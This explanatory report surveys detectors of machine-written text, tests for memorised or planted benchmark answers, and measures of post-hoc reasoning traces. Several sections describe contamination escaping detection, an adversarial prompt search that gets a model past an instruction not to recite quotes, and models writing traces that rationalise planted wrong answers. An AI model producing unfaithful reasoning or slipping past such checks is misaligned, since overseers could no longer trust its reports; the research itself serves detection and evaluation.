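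DetectGPT compares each text with altered copies of itself. A second model makes 100 copies by blanking out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, then filling the gaps. The model suspected of writing the text computes the total surprisal of the original and of every copy. The detector subtracts the original's surprisal from the copies' average, divides the difference by the standard deviation across the copies, and flags the text as machine-written if the result is large.

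Suppose a passage has a surprisal of 300 bits and its altered copies average 330. Almost any change made the passage less likely, which is typical of a model's own writing. A human passage might have 400 bits and its copies 402, because some of the replacements are likelier than the words the person chose. DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97 on news articles, and 0.95 for GPT-NeoX, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method. It is slow, and its standard form needs the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) doesn't use copies and instead compares each token with the alternatives a model could have produced there.

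Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, divides the surprisal of a text by the surprisal one would expect from a model writing at the same positions. It uses two closely related models:

score = (average surprisal of the actual tokens) / (average cross-entropy between the two models' predictions)

The denominator measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. A strange topic raises both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio changes much less. Human text scores about 1 on average, and Binoculars classifies anything below 0.901 as machine-written. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so its tokens were about a quarter less surprising than expected. In the original tests on news, stories and student essays, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human ones.

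The US Constitution scored 0.76, well inside the machine range, because language models have largely memorised it. Random strings of tokens scored about 1.35, further from the machine range than human writing is. The score therefore measures how likely a language model is to produce a text, and is only indirect evidence of whether one produced it.

### How the detectors do on newer models

Plain perplexity can still distinguish older chatbots' text from human writing. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.91 on answers from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, with human and machine answers paired by similar length. Chatbots tend to write longer answers, so without this pairing a detector could succeed by measuring length.

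The results for newer models are quite different. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on five models, including versions of OLMo 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, across seven collections of text. The detectors were not given the instruction that the models wrote from. The table gives the average AUROC across all seven collections and the separate AUROC for two of them.

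| Measure | All collections | Plain-language explanations | Biomedical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.812 | 0.929 | 0.703 |
| Average surprisal | 0.772 | 0.902 | 0.600 |
| Binoculars | 0.599 | 0.551 | 0.452 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.588 | 0.531 | 0.449 |
| Entropy peaks | 0.871 | 0.974 | 0.563 |

The two methods designed to improve on plain perplexity did worse than it did. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the expected surprisal. When a model wrote in response to an instruction instead of continuing a text, the surprisal of its tokens stayed about the same, but the cross-entropy between the two scoring models fell. This cross-entropy is the denominator of the Binoculars ratio, so the score rose towards the human range. The two-model methods did best of all when the detector had access to the model that wrote the text.

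The last row of the table is Wang and colleagues' own measure. It tracks entropy from token to token, adds up how far each peak rises above the valleys around it, and divides the total by the length of the text and its average entropy. Machine text has sharper peaks than human text. The measure had the best average, but on biomedical answers it was barely better than guessing, because human writing full of technical terms has sharp peaks too.

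Machine-rewritten scientific abstracts are just as hard to detect. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human abstracts. Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and two other public detectors each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version.

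Nakajima and Mizuno then trained their own detectors on the rewrites. Detectors trained and tested on the same model version caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. Those trained only on a company's earlier versions usually still caught more than 85% of a later version's rewrites, but they caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model Meta released in August 2026. The more two versions differed in the words they used, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). A threshold fitted to the traces of one model version could likewise fail on the next if the vocabulary changes.

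### Gzip and perplexity can disagree

Ordinary compressors give less consistent results. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, compared human and machine continuations of the same texts, all between 466 and 489 words long. Gzip compressed the machine versions further. The difference grew with length, and after about 20 sentences the machine text kept getting more compressible while the human text levelled off. On short social media posts, the human text compressed slightly further.

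*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) also found lower average ratios for machine text in three collections. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) instead found higher average ratios for machine text in 200 samples from the M4 collection.

| Collection | Human gzip ratio | Machine gzip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| PAN CLEF (essays, news, fiction) | 0.489 | 0.482 |
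| COLING (many kinds of text) | 0.591 | 0.542 |
| Ghostbuster (essays, stories, news) | 0.485 | 0.463 |
| M4 sample | 0.541 | 0.587 |

The average gzip ratio of human text differs by up to 0.106 between collections, while the largest difference between human and machine text within a collection is 0.049. Machine text in COLING is less compressible than human text in PAN CLEF, so no single threshold could work for both. Text length probably explains much of this, since the COLING texts are less than half as long as those in PAN CLEF. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the gzip ratio reflects length and subject and is not a stable sign of machine authorship.

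In the M4 sample, machine text compressed less than human text under gzip, but GPT-2 predicted it better, with a perplexity of 30.2 against 40.0. This is possible because gzip saves space only on repeated strings, while any easily guessed word lowers perplexity.

If someone writing about a broken boiler calls the repairman "Big Dave" six times, the name is very hard for a language model to predict the first time, but gzip can replace the other five mentions with pointers. A chatbot might instead write "the technician", "the engineer" and "the heating specialist", which are easy for a language model to predict but don't give gzip a repeated name to replace. The chatbot's text could easily have lower perplexity and a higher gzip ratio, meaning that it compresses less.

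Creanga and Dinu suggest much the same explanation, that models choose safe continuations but draw on a wider vocabulary than people do. In their data, the ratio of different verbs to total verbs was 0.76 for machine text and 0.57 for human text. But a wide vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because Hadad and colleagues found that GPT models used comparatively varied words and still produced more compressible text. Creanga and Dinu do not report matching the texts for length, so length may have contributed here too. The machine texts averaged 50 verbs and the human texts 62, which suggests that the machine texts were shorter, and both the gzip ratio and the share of different verbs tend to be higher in short texts.

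The study is weak evidence about current models. The sample is small, and most of the machine text came from Bloomz, an old open model. The perplexities also overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of 19.3 for human text and 12.2 for machine text.

Binoculars was right 50.3% of the time on this data, no better than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.217, which could mean that it usually ranked human text as more machine-like than machine text. But Binoculars gives machine text lower scores, so a working detector would also get an AUROC below 0.5 if the scale was not reversed in the calculation. Creanga and Dinu do not discuss the figure, so it is hard to know which happened.

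*BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, describes a compression-based detector called ZipPy. ZipPy first feeds the compressor a sample of known machine text, then measures how well the new text compresses after it. A text that shares many strings with the sample takes up little extra space. The method fails on short texts, which contain too few repeated strings for a reliable estimate. *AIDetx* (2024) also uses compression to detect machine text, following earlier work that used compressors to identify authors, languages and spam.

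Combining several such measures works better than using one. Hadad and colleagues trained a classifier on gzip ratios, word entropy, the spacing of repeated words and similar features, and it distinguished human from machine continuations with 93% accuracy. It was equally accurate at sorting the texts into human, GPT and Llama. These features therefore carry a lot of information about which family of models wrote a text, so a difference in compressibility between two models' traces could just be a difference in style.

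### Perplexity after shuffling

*Luminol-AIDetect*, a method from April 2026, measures how much a text depends on the order of its sentences. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the text is a single sentence, and uses the small model GPT-Neo to compute the perplexity before and after. The idea is that language models are good at making each sentence follow from the last, so shuffling should disrupt their text more than it disrupts human writing.

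The method calculates the sum, difference, ratio, log-ratio and percentage change of the two perplexities. For each of these measures, it has already fitted one curve to known human texts of the same kind and another to known machine texts. It labels each value human or machine according to which curve makes that value more likely, then classifies the text by the majority of the five labels.

On RAID, a benchmark with 11 text generators and eight kinds of text, the method wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts and missed 3.1% of machine texts, while Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.5% and missed 1.7%. The method's worst result on RAID was for scientific abstracts, where it missed 15.3% of machine texts. On news articles in 18 languages, it missed 8.7% of machine texts and Binoculars missed 82.3%.

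These results may not carry over to newer models. RAID dates from 2024, and the machine texts used to fit the curves came from GPT-3. Binoculars also did well on RAID, but did badly in the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Nakajima and Mizuno. Another limitation is that fitting the curves requires labelled human and machine examples for every new kind of text.

### Formal writing and false alarms

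Formal human writing uses a limited vocabulary and many stock phrases, which makes it look more like a model's. In Creanga and Dinu's study, a neural network detector trained on labelled examples flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written. Raising its threshold enough to remove these false alarms left it catching only 1.2% of machine text. The detector was not a perplexity test, so the result is not direct evidence about perplexity, but it shows that the problem is not limited to one type of detector. Pudasaini and colleagues also found false alarms on human technical writing and attributed them to its restricted vocabulary.

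Detectors don't always misclassify formal writing. Hans and colleagues cite a finding that commercial detectors flagged 48–76% of essays by non-native speakers of English as machine-written. Their detector, Binoculars, classified 99.67% of a similar set of essays correctly, and correcting the grammar didn't change its accuracy.

Most reasoning traces are closer to technical writing than to news or stories. They restate the question, repeat symbols and use the same few connecting phrases, and much of their content is arithmetic that a good scoring model can predict. A low perplexity may therefore mean only that the problem was routine. The choice of scoring model adds to the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues found that switching to a different model family affected results more than changing model size within the same family.

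### From authorship to faithfulness

All these detectors look for differences between human and machine writing, but faithful and unfaithful traces are both machine-written, often by the same model in answer to the same question. Even a perfect detector of machine text would flag both. If the two traces have the same wording, as in the coin example, perplexity, gzip and shuffling can't separate them.

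Unfaithful reasoning traces might differ from faithful ones on average, for example by being shorter or more fluent, and some researchers use perplexity to look for missing steps. The studies of human and machine text suggest that a fair test for such differences should compare traces of similar length, from the same model, on the same questions. Otherwise a detector could succeed by recognizing the subject or the model's style.

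Traces have two advantages over anonymous text. The question is usually known, so researchers can give it to the scoring model along with the trace. This removes most of the capybara problem, in which machine text gets a high perplexity because the scoring model lacks the unusual prompt that produced it. Researchers working with open models can also use the probabilities of the model that wrote the trace, the condition in which the two-model detectors did best.

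## Experiments with memorised text and planted benchmark answers

Text that a model has memorised takes few bits to encode, but so does any text that is easy to predict. Researchers therefore compare the number of bits the model needs with the number needed by another model or compressor that has not memorised the text. To test this method, they train models on chosen texts or answers and check whether it detects them.

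### Counting memorised bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate what a model knows about one particular text, which they call unintended memorisation, from what it knows about text of that kind, which they call generalisation. They need two models for this: the trained model and a reference model, which for ordinary text is usually larger and has learned from much more data. The memorised bits of a text x are

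−log₂ p_ref(x) − min(−log₂ p_ref(x), −log₂ p_model(x))

If a passage takes 200 bits to encode under the reference model and 140 under the trained model, the trained model holds 60 bits of information about that passage that general knowledge doesn't explain. If the passage took 230 bits under the trained model, that amount would be counted as zero.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2^100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A reference model that can do the arithmetic will also predict the digits, so they don't count as memorised when the trained model predicts them. The result depends heavily on the reference model. If it can't do the arithmetic, an answer that the trained model worked out will look memorised. This is a real risk with reasoning traces because models differ so much in what they can calculate.

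Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. As the training set grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. The maximum averaged 3.51 bits per parameter (the adjustable numbers in a model) at 16-bit precision. A model with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 of the strings. At 32-bit precision the average was 3.83, so doubling the space for each parameter raised capacity by less than a tenth. These figures are lower limits, because training may not find the best way to store the strings.

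If the rate holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.5 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. The model can't have memorised most of that text word for word, but it could store every published mathematics benchmark.

A common test for memorisation is to give a model the start of a passage and see whether it produces the rest. Experiments using web pages instead of random strings undermine this test. When the training set was very small, the models completed every passage from its first 32 tokens. As the set grew, the rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for passages the models had never seen, so by then the successful completions came from generalisation. The test also missed memorisation in some models, which could not complete any of their training passages even though a simple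 threshold on surprisal identified those passages with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing.

The surprisal test also gets weaker as the training set grows. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula to the test's scores and checked it on two larger models. Where the formula predicted 0.55, they measured 0.53 and 0.55. For models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, as all current models are, the formula predicts that the test will do no better than guessing. This prediction applies to an average passage in a very large training set. A benchmark that a developer uses for fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of examples) should be easier to detect.

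### Ordinary compressors, short prompts and coarser weights

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a test that takes less compute, comparing a text's perplexity under the suspect model with its compressed size under zlib, a compressor that works like gzip. If the perplexity is unusually low relative to the compressed size, the model may have memorised the text. The word "cat" repeated a hundred times has low perplexity but also compresses well, so its low perplexity doesn't suggest memorisation.

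*Llamazip* compared LLaMA3 with Brotli, an ordinary compressor, on two classic novels and three texts published after LLaMA3. Brotli reduced all five to between 28% and 31% of their original size. With LLaMA3 as the predictor, the three recent texts shrank to 25–27%, *Frankenstein* to 3.7% and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to 2.5%. The novels were almost certainly in LLaMA3's training data, although Meta has not published a list that would confirm it.

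Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, measure memorisation by the length of the prompt needed to reproduce a text. Their adversarial compression ratio is the length of the text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. If the shortest such prompt for a 20-token text is 5 tokens long, the ratio is 4. The text counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. A higher ratio means more compression, the opposite of the compression ratio used so far. The measure doesn't use probabilities. They argue that small changes to a model's weights can alter perplexity a great deal, and that a developer could rescale the probabilities to hide memorisation without changing the model's most likely token.

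A search program looks for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce the target text. It starts with five random tokens and adjusts them repeatedly. If the model then produces the target, the program tries again with one token fewer. Otherwise, it tries again with five more. The program may miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio of target length to prompt length could be higher than the one it finds.

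The prompts the search finds are often meaningless. When it added two tokens to a request for a famous quote, Llama-2-7B-chat gave one particular saying about imperfection. The model refused when instructed not to give famous quotes, but the search then found another short addition that made it produce the saying again. The model still contained the text, and a test that relied on ordinary requests would have missed it.

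However, a high ratio does not show that a model has memorised a reasoning trace. The prompt "count from 1 to 1000" produces thousands of tokens and therefore a very high ratio, but nobody would say that the model had memorised the list. Schwarzschild and colleagues set such prompts aside as a grey area because their interest is in copyright. A reasoning trace is very often a long output that follows from a short question, so its ratio will be high whether the model recalls the steps or works them out.

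Another approach is to damage the model and see what it loses. A rule takes fewer bits to store than a long list of unrelated items, so a model with less room should lose the list first. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, trained some GPT-2 models on integer sequences generated by short formulas and others on random sequences of the same integers. They then rounded the models' weights more and more coarsely. Accuracy on the random sequences collapsed far sooner than accuracy on the rule-based ones.

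*Llamazip* has a similar result for ordinary text. Switching LLaMA3 from 16-bit weights and a 2,048-token context to 4-bit weights and a 16-token context made the compressed *Alice* 12 times larger, but a compressed recent novel only 1.2 times larger. This is promising as a test for memorised answers, but neither experiment involved reasoning traces. Lotfi and colleagues also used separate models for the two kinds of sequence, so their result doesn't show how a single model would behave if it had both learned a method and memorised some of the answers.

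### Planting benchmark questions in a reasoning model

Contamination occurs when benchmark questions get into a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers, and its reasoning traces may then be recited from memory or written to fit those answers. Developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers who want to test a detector have to contaminate a model themselves.

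In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly picked half of the questions in each of six mathematics and science benchmarks and added them, with worked solutions by a stronger model, to the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's average accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% when it was fine-tuned without these questions. They then tested whether ten detectors could tell the planted questions from the other half.

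In practice, a detector is run with the question but without the solution that the developer trained the model on. Wang and colleagues therefore had the model write eight new responses to each question, ran each detector on these reasoning traces, and averaged its scores over the eight.

After fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning on clean questions. In this training, the model writes several solutions to each question, a program checks the final answers, and the tokens in the better solutions become more likely. The table gives AUROCs for five of the detectors. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which contamination was the final stage of training for four models that could already reason.

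| Detector | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Contaminated last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference model (LiRA) | 0.891 | 0.801 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Average surprisal | 0.755 | 0.613 | 0.55–0.63 |
| Surprisal of the least likely tokens | 0.750 | 0.613 | 0.55–0.62 |
| Surprisal of the most likely tokens | 0.698 | 0.524 | 0.51–0.59 |
| zlib comparison | 0.534 | 0.481 | 0.49–0.53 |

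The zlib comparison failed even before reinforcement learning. LiRA did best, but it requires access to the kind of data the developer trained on, which an outsider rarely has. The three detectors that use surprisal alone averaged 0.73 at first, but performed close to chance after a longer run of 156 steps. Released reasoning models are often trained for many more steps.

Wang and colleagues found two reasons to reject the explanation that the model had simply forgotten the planted questions. The model kept most of its advantage, averaging 5 points higher in accuracy than a model given the same reinforcement learning after clean fine-tuning. And when they included the planted questions in the reinforcement learning, so that the model kept seeing them, the AUROCs fell by about as much or more. Extra training in general wasn't responsible either, since four more rounds of ordinary fine-tuning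 on clean data left the contamination as easy to detect as before.

### Why reinforcement learning hides the evidence

Surprisal-based detectors rely on the model's correct solutions to planted questions having lower surprisal than its correct solutions to unseen ones. Suppose the averages are 0.3 and 0.5 bits per token. If training lowers them to 0.2 and 0.25, the model is more confident about both kinds of solution, but the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05 bits per token.

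Wang and colleagues attribute the shrinking to clipping, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. During an update, the training program divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the solution. Once this ratio is too far from 1, clipping stops the token from influencing the update. This keeps a few unusual solutions from changing the model too much.

For a small update of size η, they show that the average surprisal of correct solutions to a question changes by approximately

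Δ = −ημ + ηβ

Here μ is the average push training gives the tokens of correct solutions, and β is the covariance between a solution's surprisal and the total push on it. The gap shrinks if Δ is lower for unseen questions than for planted ones.

Without clipping, μ is larger for unseen questions because the model has more to learn from them, but β is larger too, and the two effects roughly cancel. With clipping, the most surprising correct solutions lose much of their influence. This makes β negative, especially for unseen questions, whose correct solutions vary most in surprisal. The surprisal of those solutions then falls faster, and the gap closes.

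The derivation makes strong simplifying assumptions, including that the reinforcement learning uses the benchmark questions. Comparing training with and without clipping gives better evidence. In the table below, RAFT is a simple method that trains the model on its own correct solutions. RAFT++ adds the probability ratio and clipping, and GRPO is the method from the main experiment.

| Training after contamination | Clipping | AUROC of average surprisal |
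|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.755 |
| RAFT | no | 0.775 |
| RAFT++ | yes | 0.576 |
| RAFT++ | no | 0.744 |
| GRPO | yes | 0.613 |
| GRPO | no | 0.733 |

The pattern is clear, but it may exaggerate the effect. Wang and colleagues ended a run early if the model collapsed. Clipping is meant to prevent collapse, so the runs without it may have been shorter.

Contamination in the last stage of training also evades the detectors, but reinforcement learning can't be the reason, because none follows it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the four reasoning models only on the planted half of each benchmark, with full traces. Average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 60.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 59.8% to 69.2% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Surprisal fell by about the same amount on planted and unseen questions, so the detectors could barely distinguish them.

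Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how to solve such questions instead of memorising particular traces. If so, the low AUROCs are not entirely a failure of the detectors. The experiment controls which questions a model has seen, but not whether the model recalls the answer or works it out, and a model trained on a question may still be reasoning when it sees that question again. This difference matters a great deal for judging whether a trace is faithful, but hardly matters for judging a leaderboard, because the scores are inflated either way.

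### Contamination during reinforcement learning

Benchmark questions can also enter training during reinforcement learning. The model then trains only on its own attempts, not on a fixed solution, so no particular text becomes unusually probable. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted half of the questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME (an American mathematics competition) among about 46,000 others. They ran similar tests with two sets of artificial logic puzzles, which no model could have seen before.

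Perplexity performed barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.53 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Entropy alone was also unreliable, because reinforcement learning leaves a model with low entropy on most tokens, even for questions that weren't in its training data.

Tao and colleagues reasoned that repeated rewards should tie the model to one way of solving a planted question, so it should find it hard to solve the question differently. Their method, Self-Critique, has three steps:

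1. The model answers the question, always choosing its most probable token, and the program records the entropy at each position.
2. The model gets the question again along with its first answer and an instruction to solve it another way. The program records the entropies of the second answer.
3. The program compares the two lists of entropies. A high similarity suggests that the question was in the training data.

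The similarity is the cosine of the two lists, with the shorter one padded with zeros, multiplied by a length ratio. This ratio is the shorter list's length before padding divided by the longer list's length. Suppose the first answer has entropies (0, 2, 0, 1) and the second has (0, 2, 1), which becomes (0, 2, 1, 0) after padding. The dot product is 4 and each list has norm √5, so the cosine is 4/5. Multiplying by the length ratio of 3/4 gives a similarity of 0.6.

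Self-Critique had an average AUROC of 0.70 for the Qwen model and 0.64 for the DeepSeek model, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best existing method. On a smaller Qwen model, it scored 0.60 or 0.61 with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms used for training. Self-Critique doesn't need the full list of token probabilities. With only the top three at each position, which some commercial services provide, its AUROC on AIME 2025 was 0.70 instead of 0.72.

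These results are better than guessing but too weak to show that a particular question was planted. The AIME figures are also uncertain, because each year's competition has only 30 questions. With 15 planted and 15 clean, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 is about 0.09. On the two sets of logic puzzles, Qwen's AUROCs were 0.66 and 0.67. A variant that compares entropies with and without unrelated text before the question reached 0.77 on one of those sets.

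A high score shows that the model returns to the same line of reasoning when told to depart from it. This could be recitation, but a student who has practised one derivation many times will also repeat it, and may understand every step. Contamination during reinforcement learning may not help the model much. When Wang and colleagues included benchmark questions only at that stage, accuracy after a short run was not significantly different from accuracy after a run without them.

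### Looking for recall inside a trace

All of these tests give one result per question, but a trace can mix recalled phrases with steps that the model worked out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish the two in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, using OLMo 2, one of the few capable models whose whole training text is public and searchable.

STIM takes the model's 20 most probable candidates at each position and checks whether their probabilities rise and fall with their frequencies in the training text. It computes three scores, each based on a different frequency. The local score uses how often each candidate follows the words just before it. The long-range score uses how often it appears together with the most influential words of the question, and the mid-range score does the same with words from the trace so far. Each score is a rank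 correlation, so 1 means that the candidates have the same order when ranked by probability as when ranked by frequency.

In one example, OLMo had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list, and it incorrectly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, compared with a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, so the model may have continued a familiar phrase instead of counting.

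Li and colleagues tested OLMo on four tasks, each in a familiar and an unusual version. Changing the numbers in school maths problems to larger ones, decimals or binary cut its accuracy from 82.0% to 25.6%. Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than wrong ones in the familiar versions, but the reverse was true in the unusual versions. Recall helps the model when a question resembles its training text and misleads it otherwise, so a high score alone isn't enough to judge whether a step can be trusted.

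The scores are somewhat useful for finding mistakes. Within a step labelled as wrong, the highest-scoring token was a wrong token 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a token picked at random. For maths problems, the figures were 45.5% and 15.8%. Other models labelled the steps and tokens, and some labels may be mistaken.

Li and colleagues also report that local memorisation caused up to 67% of wrong tokens. I think this is an overstatement, because the figure is the share of wrong tokens for which the local score was the highest of the three, and one score has to be highest even if memorisation played no part. A high correlation doesn't prove recall either. After "7 × 8 =", the most frequent continuation is also correct, so a model that multiplied the numbers would give it a high probability too.

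### Planted answers against written reasoning

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted wrong answers directly, which gives much better control over what the model recalls. They took multiple-choice questions that a model could answer correctly and fine-tuned it to give a particular wrong answer to each one, without any reasoning. When the model later wrote a trace and still chose the planted answer, the answer had most likely come from memory.

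They also took the model's original reasoning, added a line such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", and let the model continue. The planted answer and the added line each changed some answers in every model and subject they tried. When both pointed to the same wrong option, the model chose it more often than with either one alone.

In the most informative test, the added line and the planted memory pointed to different wrong options. A version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces followed the added line in 37.8% of answers and the planted memory in 38.1%. After reinforcement learning on maths and logic questions, the shares fell to 25.9% and 26.2%. The researchers then alternated reinforcement learning with training that made the model forget memorised answers, which reduced the shares to 19.7% and 23.4%. This also raised accuracy on maths and logic questions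 to 89.1%, from 72.5% for the original model.

*Reasoning or Retrieval?* interprets low shares as a sign that reasoning dominates. This is plausible for the planted answers but less clear for the added line, since a model whose answer did not depend on its trace at all would also be unaffected by a line inserted into it. The test shows how easily a model is misled, but a model that resists may be relying either on its own steps or on an answer it already had.

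Some of the models with planted answers wrote traces that argued for the wrong answer. Small models and those trained to imitate another model's traces did this more often. The paper calls these traces post-hoc explanations. Most are probably rationalisations, but the fine-tuning could also have changed a fact that the model then used in its steps, which would make the trace a faithful account of a mistake. These traces would be a good test for perplexity or compression, because the experimenter knows where the answer came from.

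The researchers also searched the imitation-trained Llama for attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, whose activity predicted whether the model would give the planted answer. Replacing the activity of the most predictive 5% with that of the same heads in the original model restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. The reverse replacement produced the planted answer in 89.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% for randomly chosen heads. In this model, the choice between memory and reasoning therefore depended on a small part of the network, at least for maths and logic questions with answers planted by fine-tuning. Answers that a model memorised during its original training may not depend on the same heads.

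## Experiments with traces written after the answer or with steps removed

A model with a planted answer may or may not have settled on it before it starts writing. Experimenters can remove this doubt by showing a model the answer and asking for reasoning that leads to it. They can also delete steps from a complete trace. In both cases, they know that the text is not the full derivation, so they can test whether entropy or perplexity reveals this.

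### Reasoning towards a known answer

People who train language models often have good answers to questions but no written reasoning to go with them, so they ask a model to fill in the steps. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, point out that the model writing such a trace can see the answer, but a model trained on the trace will have to reason without it. They call the answer's influence on the trace anchoring and propose three measures of it. In the formulas below, Q is the question, A the answer and R the trace.

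Lexical anchoring is word overlap with the answer. It leaves out common function words and words that are already in the question, and gives rare words more weight:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) · min(n_R(w), n_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) · n_A(w)

n_R(w) and n_A(w) count how often the word w occurs in the trace and in the answer, and idf(w) is larger for rarer words. Suppose someone asks how to keep basil fresh, and the answer adds the words "stems" (weight 3), "jar" (weight 2) and "water" (weight 1). A trace that contains "jar" and "water" but not "stems" scores (2 + 1)/6 = 0.5.

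Trajectory anchoring is the average fall in token entropy when the answer is visible:

A_traj = (1/|R|) Σ [H(r_t | Q, R_<t) − H(r_t | Q, A, R_<t)]

The sum runs over every token r_t in the trace, |R| is the number of tokens, and R_<t is the part of the trace before r_t. A model reads the same finished trace twice, once with the answer in its prompt and once without. If the model gives equal probability to four possible next words without the answer and to only two with it, the entropy at that position falls from 2 bits to 1. To save computing time, Peng and colleagues measured the fall at only five positions, from 10% to 90% of the way through each trace.

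Probabilistic anchoring is the share of the answer's surprisal that the trace removes:

A_prob = [s(A | Q) − s(A | Q, R)] / s(A | Q)

Here s is the average surprisal per token of the answer. If the answer costs 2 bits per token given the question alone and 1.5 given the question and the trace, the score is 0.25. Negative values count as zero. (Some training methods use a close relative of this measure, mutual information, as a reward.)

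Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer helps to predict the trace, and probabilistic anchoring measures how much the trace helps to predict the answer. For an ideal predictor, the total number of bits saved would be the same in both directions on average, because mutual information is symmetric. The scores can still differ because trajectory anchoring is an average per token of the trace, while probabilistic anchoring is a share of the answer's surprisal. A real language model may also predict much better in one direction than in the other.

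### Four reference conditions and four zones

Peng and colleagues took 10,000 questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had Qwen3-Max write a chatbot-style answer to each and repeatedly improve it. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote the traces and supplied the probabilities for scoring them.

The researchers built four kinds of reference text to find out what high and low scores look like. Two are ordinary model output and two are artificial.

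| Reference text | Trajectory anchoring | Probabilistic anchoring | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace written from the question alone | low | low | Reason |
| The same kind of trace, followed by padding and a jumble of terms from the answer | low | high | Encode |
| The start of the answer, with most content words replaced by placeholders | high | low | Monitor |
| The answer itself, used as the trace | high | high | Copy |

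The jumble reveals a lot about the answer, but even a reader who has the answer can't easily predict which term comes next. The placeholders in the masked answer reveal little about the answer, but a reader who has the answer can predict nearly every token of the masked version.

Peng and colleagues then rescale each raw score to 0–100. Zero is the average for traces written from the question alone (blind traces), 50 is the median of the four prompting methods they compared, and 100 is twice as far from the blind average as that median. A trace counts as Reason if it scores below 50 on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring, so the boundary depends on which methods are compared.

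The zones are not entirely stable across models either. When Peng and colleagues repeated the work with Qwen3-8B, the reference text meant to represent the Encode zone scored 70 on trajectory anchoring, which puts it on the Copy side of the boundary.

### Telling the model to conceal the answer

Peng and colleagues tried to get more natural reasoning by telling the model not to reveal the answer in its trace. They used one prompt that forbids any mention or hint of the solution, and a stronger one that adds a threat of severe punishment by "the Almighty Ruler".

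Another method has the model write a numbered outline before the trace. Each step in the outline has a label, such as planning, inference or checking, and a short description of what to do without the result ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). The model then follows the outline to write the trace. The model can see the answer throughout.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Traces in the Reason zone |
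|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Conceal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Conceal, stronger version | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

The stronger concealment prompt lowered word overlap slightly, from 41.9 to 40.5, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.7. Someone checking only word overlap would therefore have concluded that concealment helped. The outline lowered all three scores. Its traces were on average only 23 tokens shorter than the neutral ones, too small a difference to explain the result, and were almost as likely to lead toward the right kind of answer (98.9% against 99.6%).

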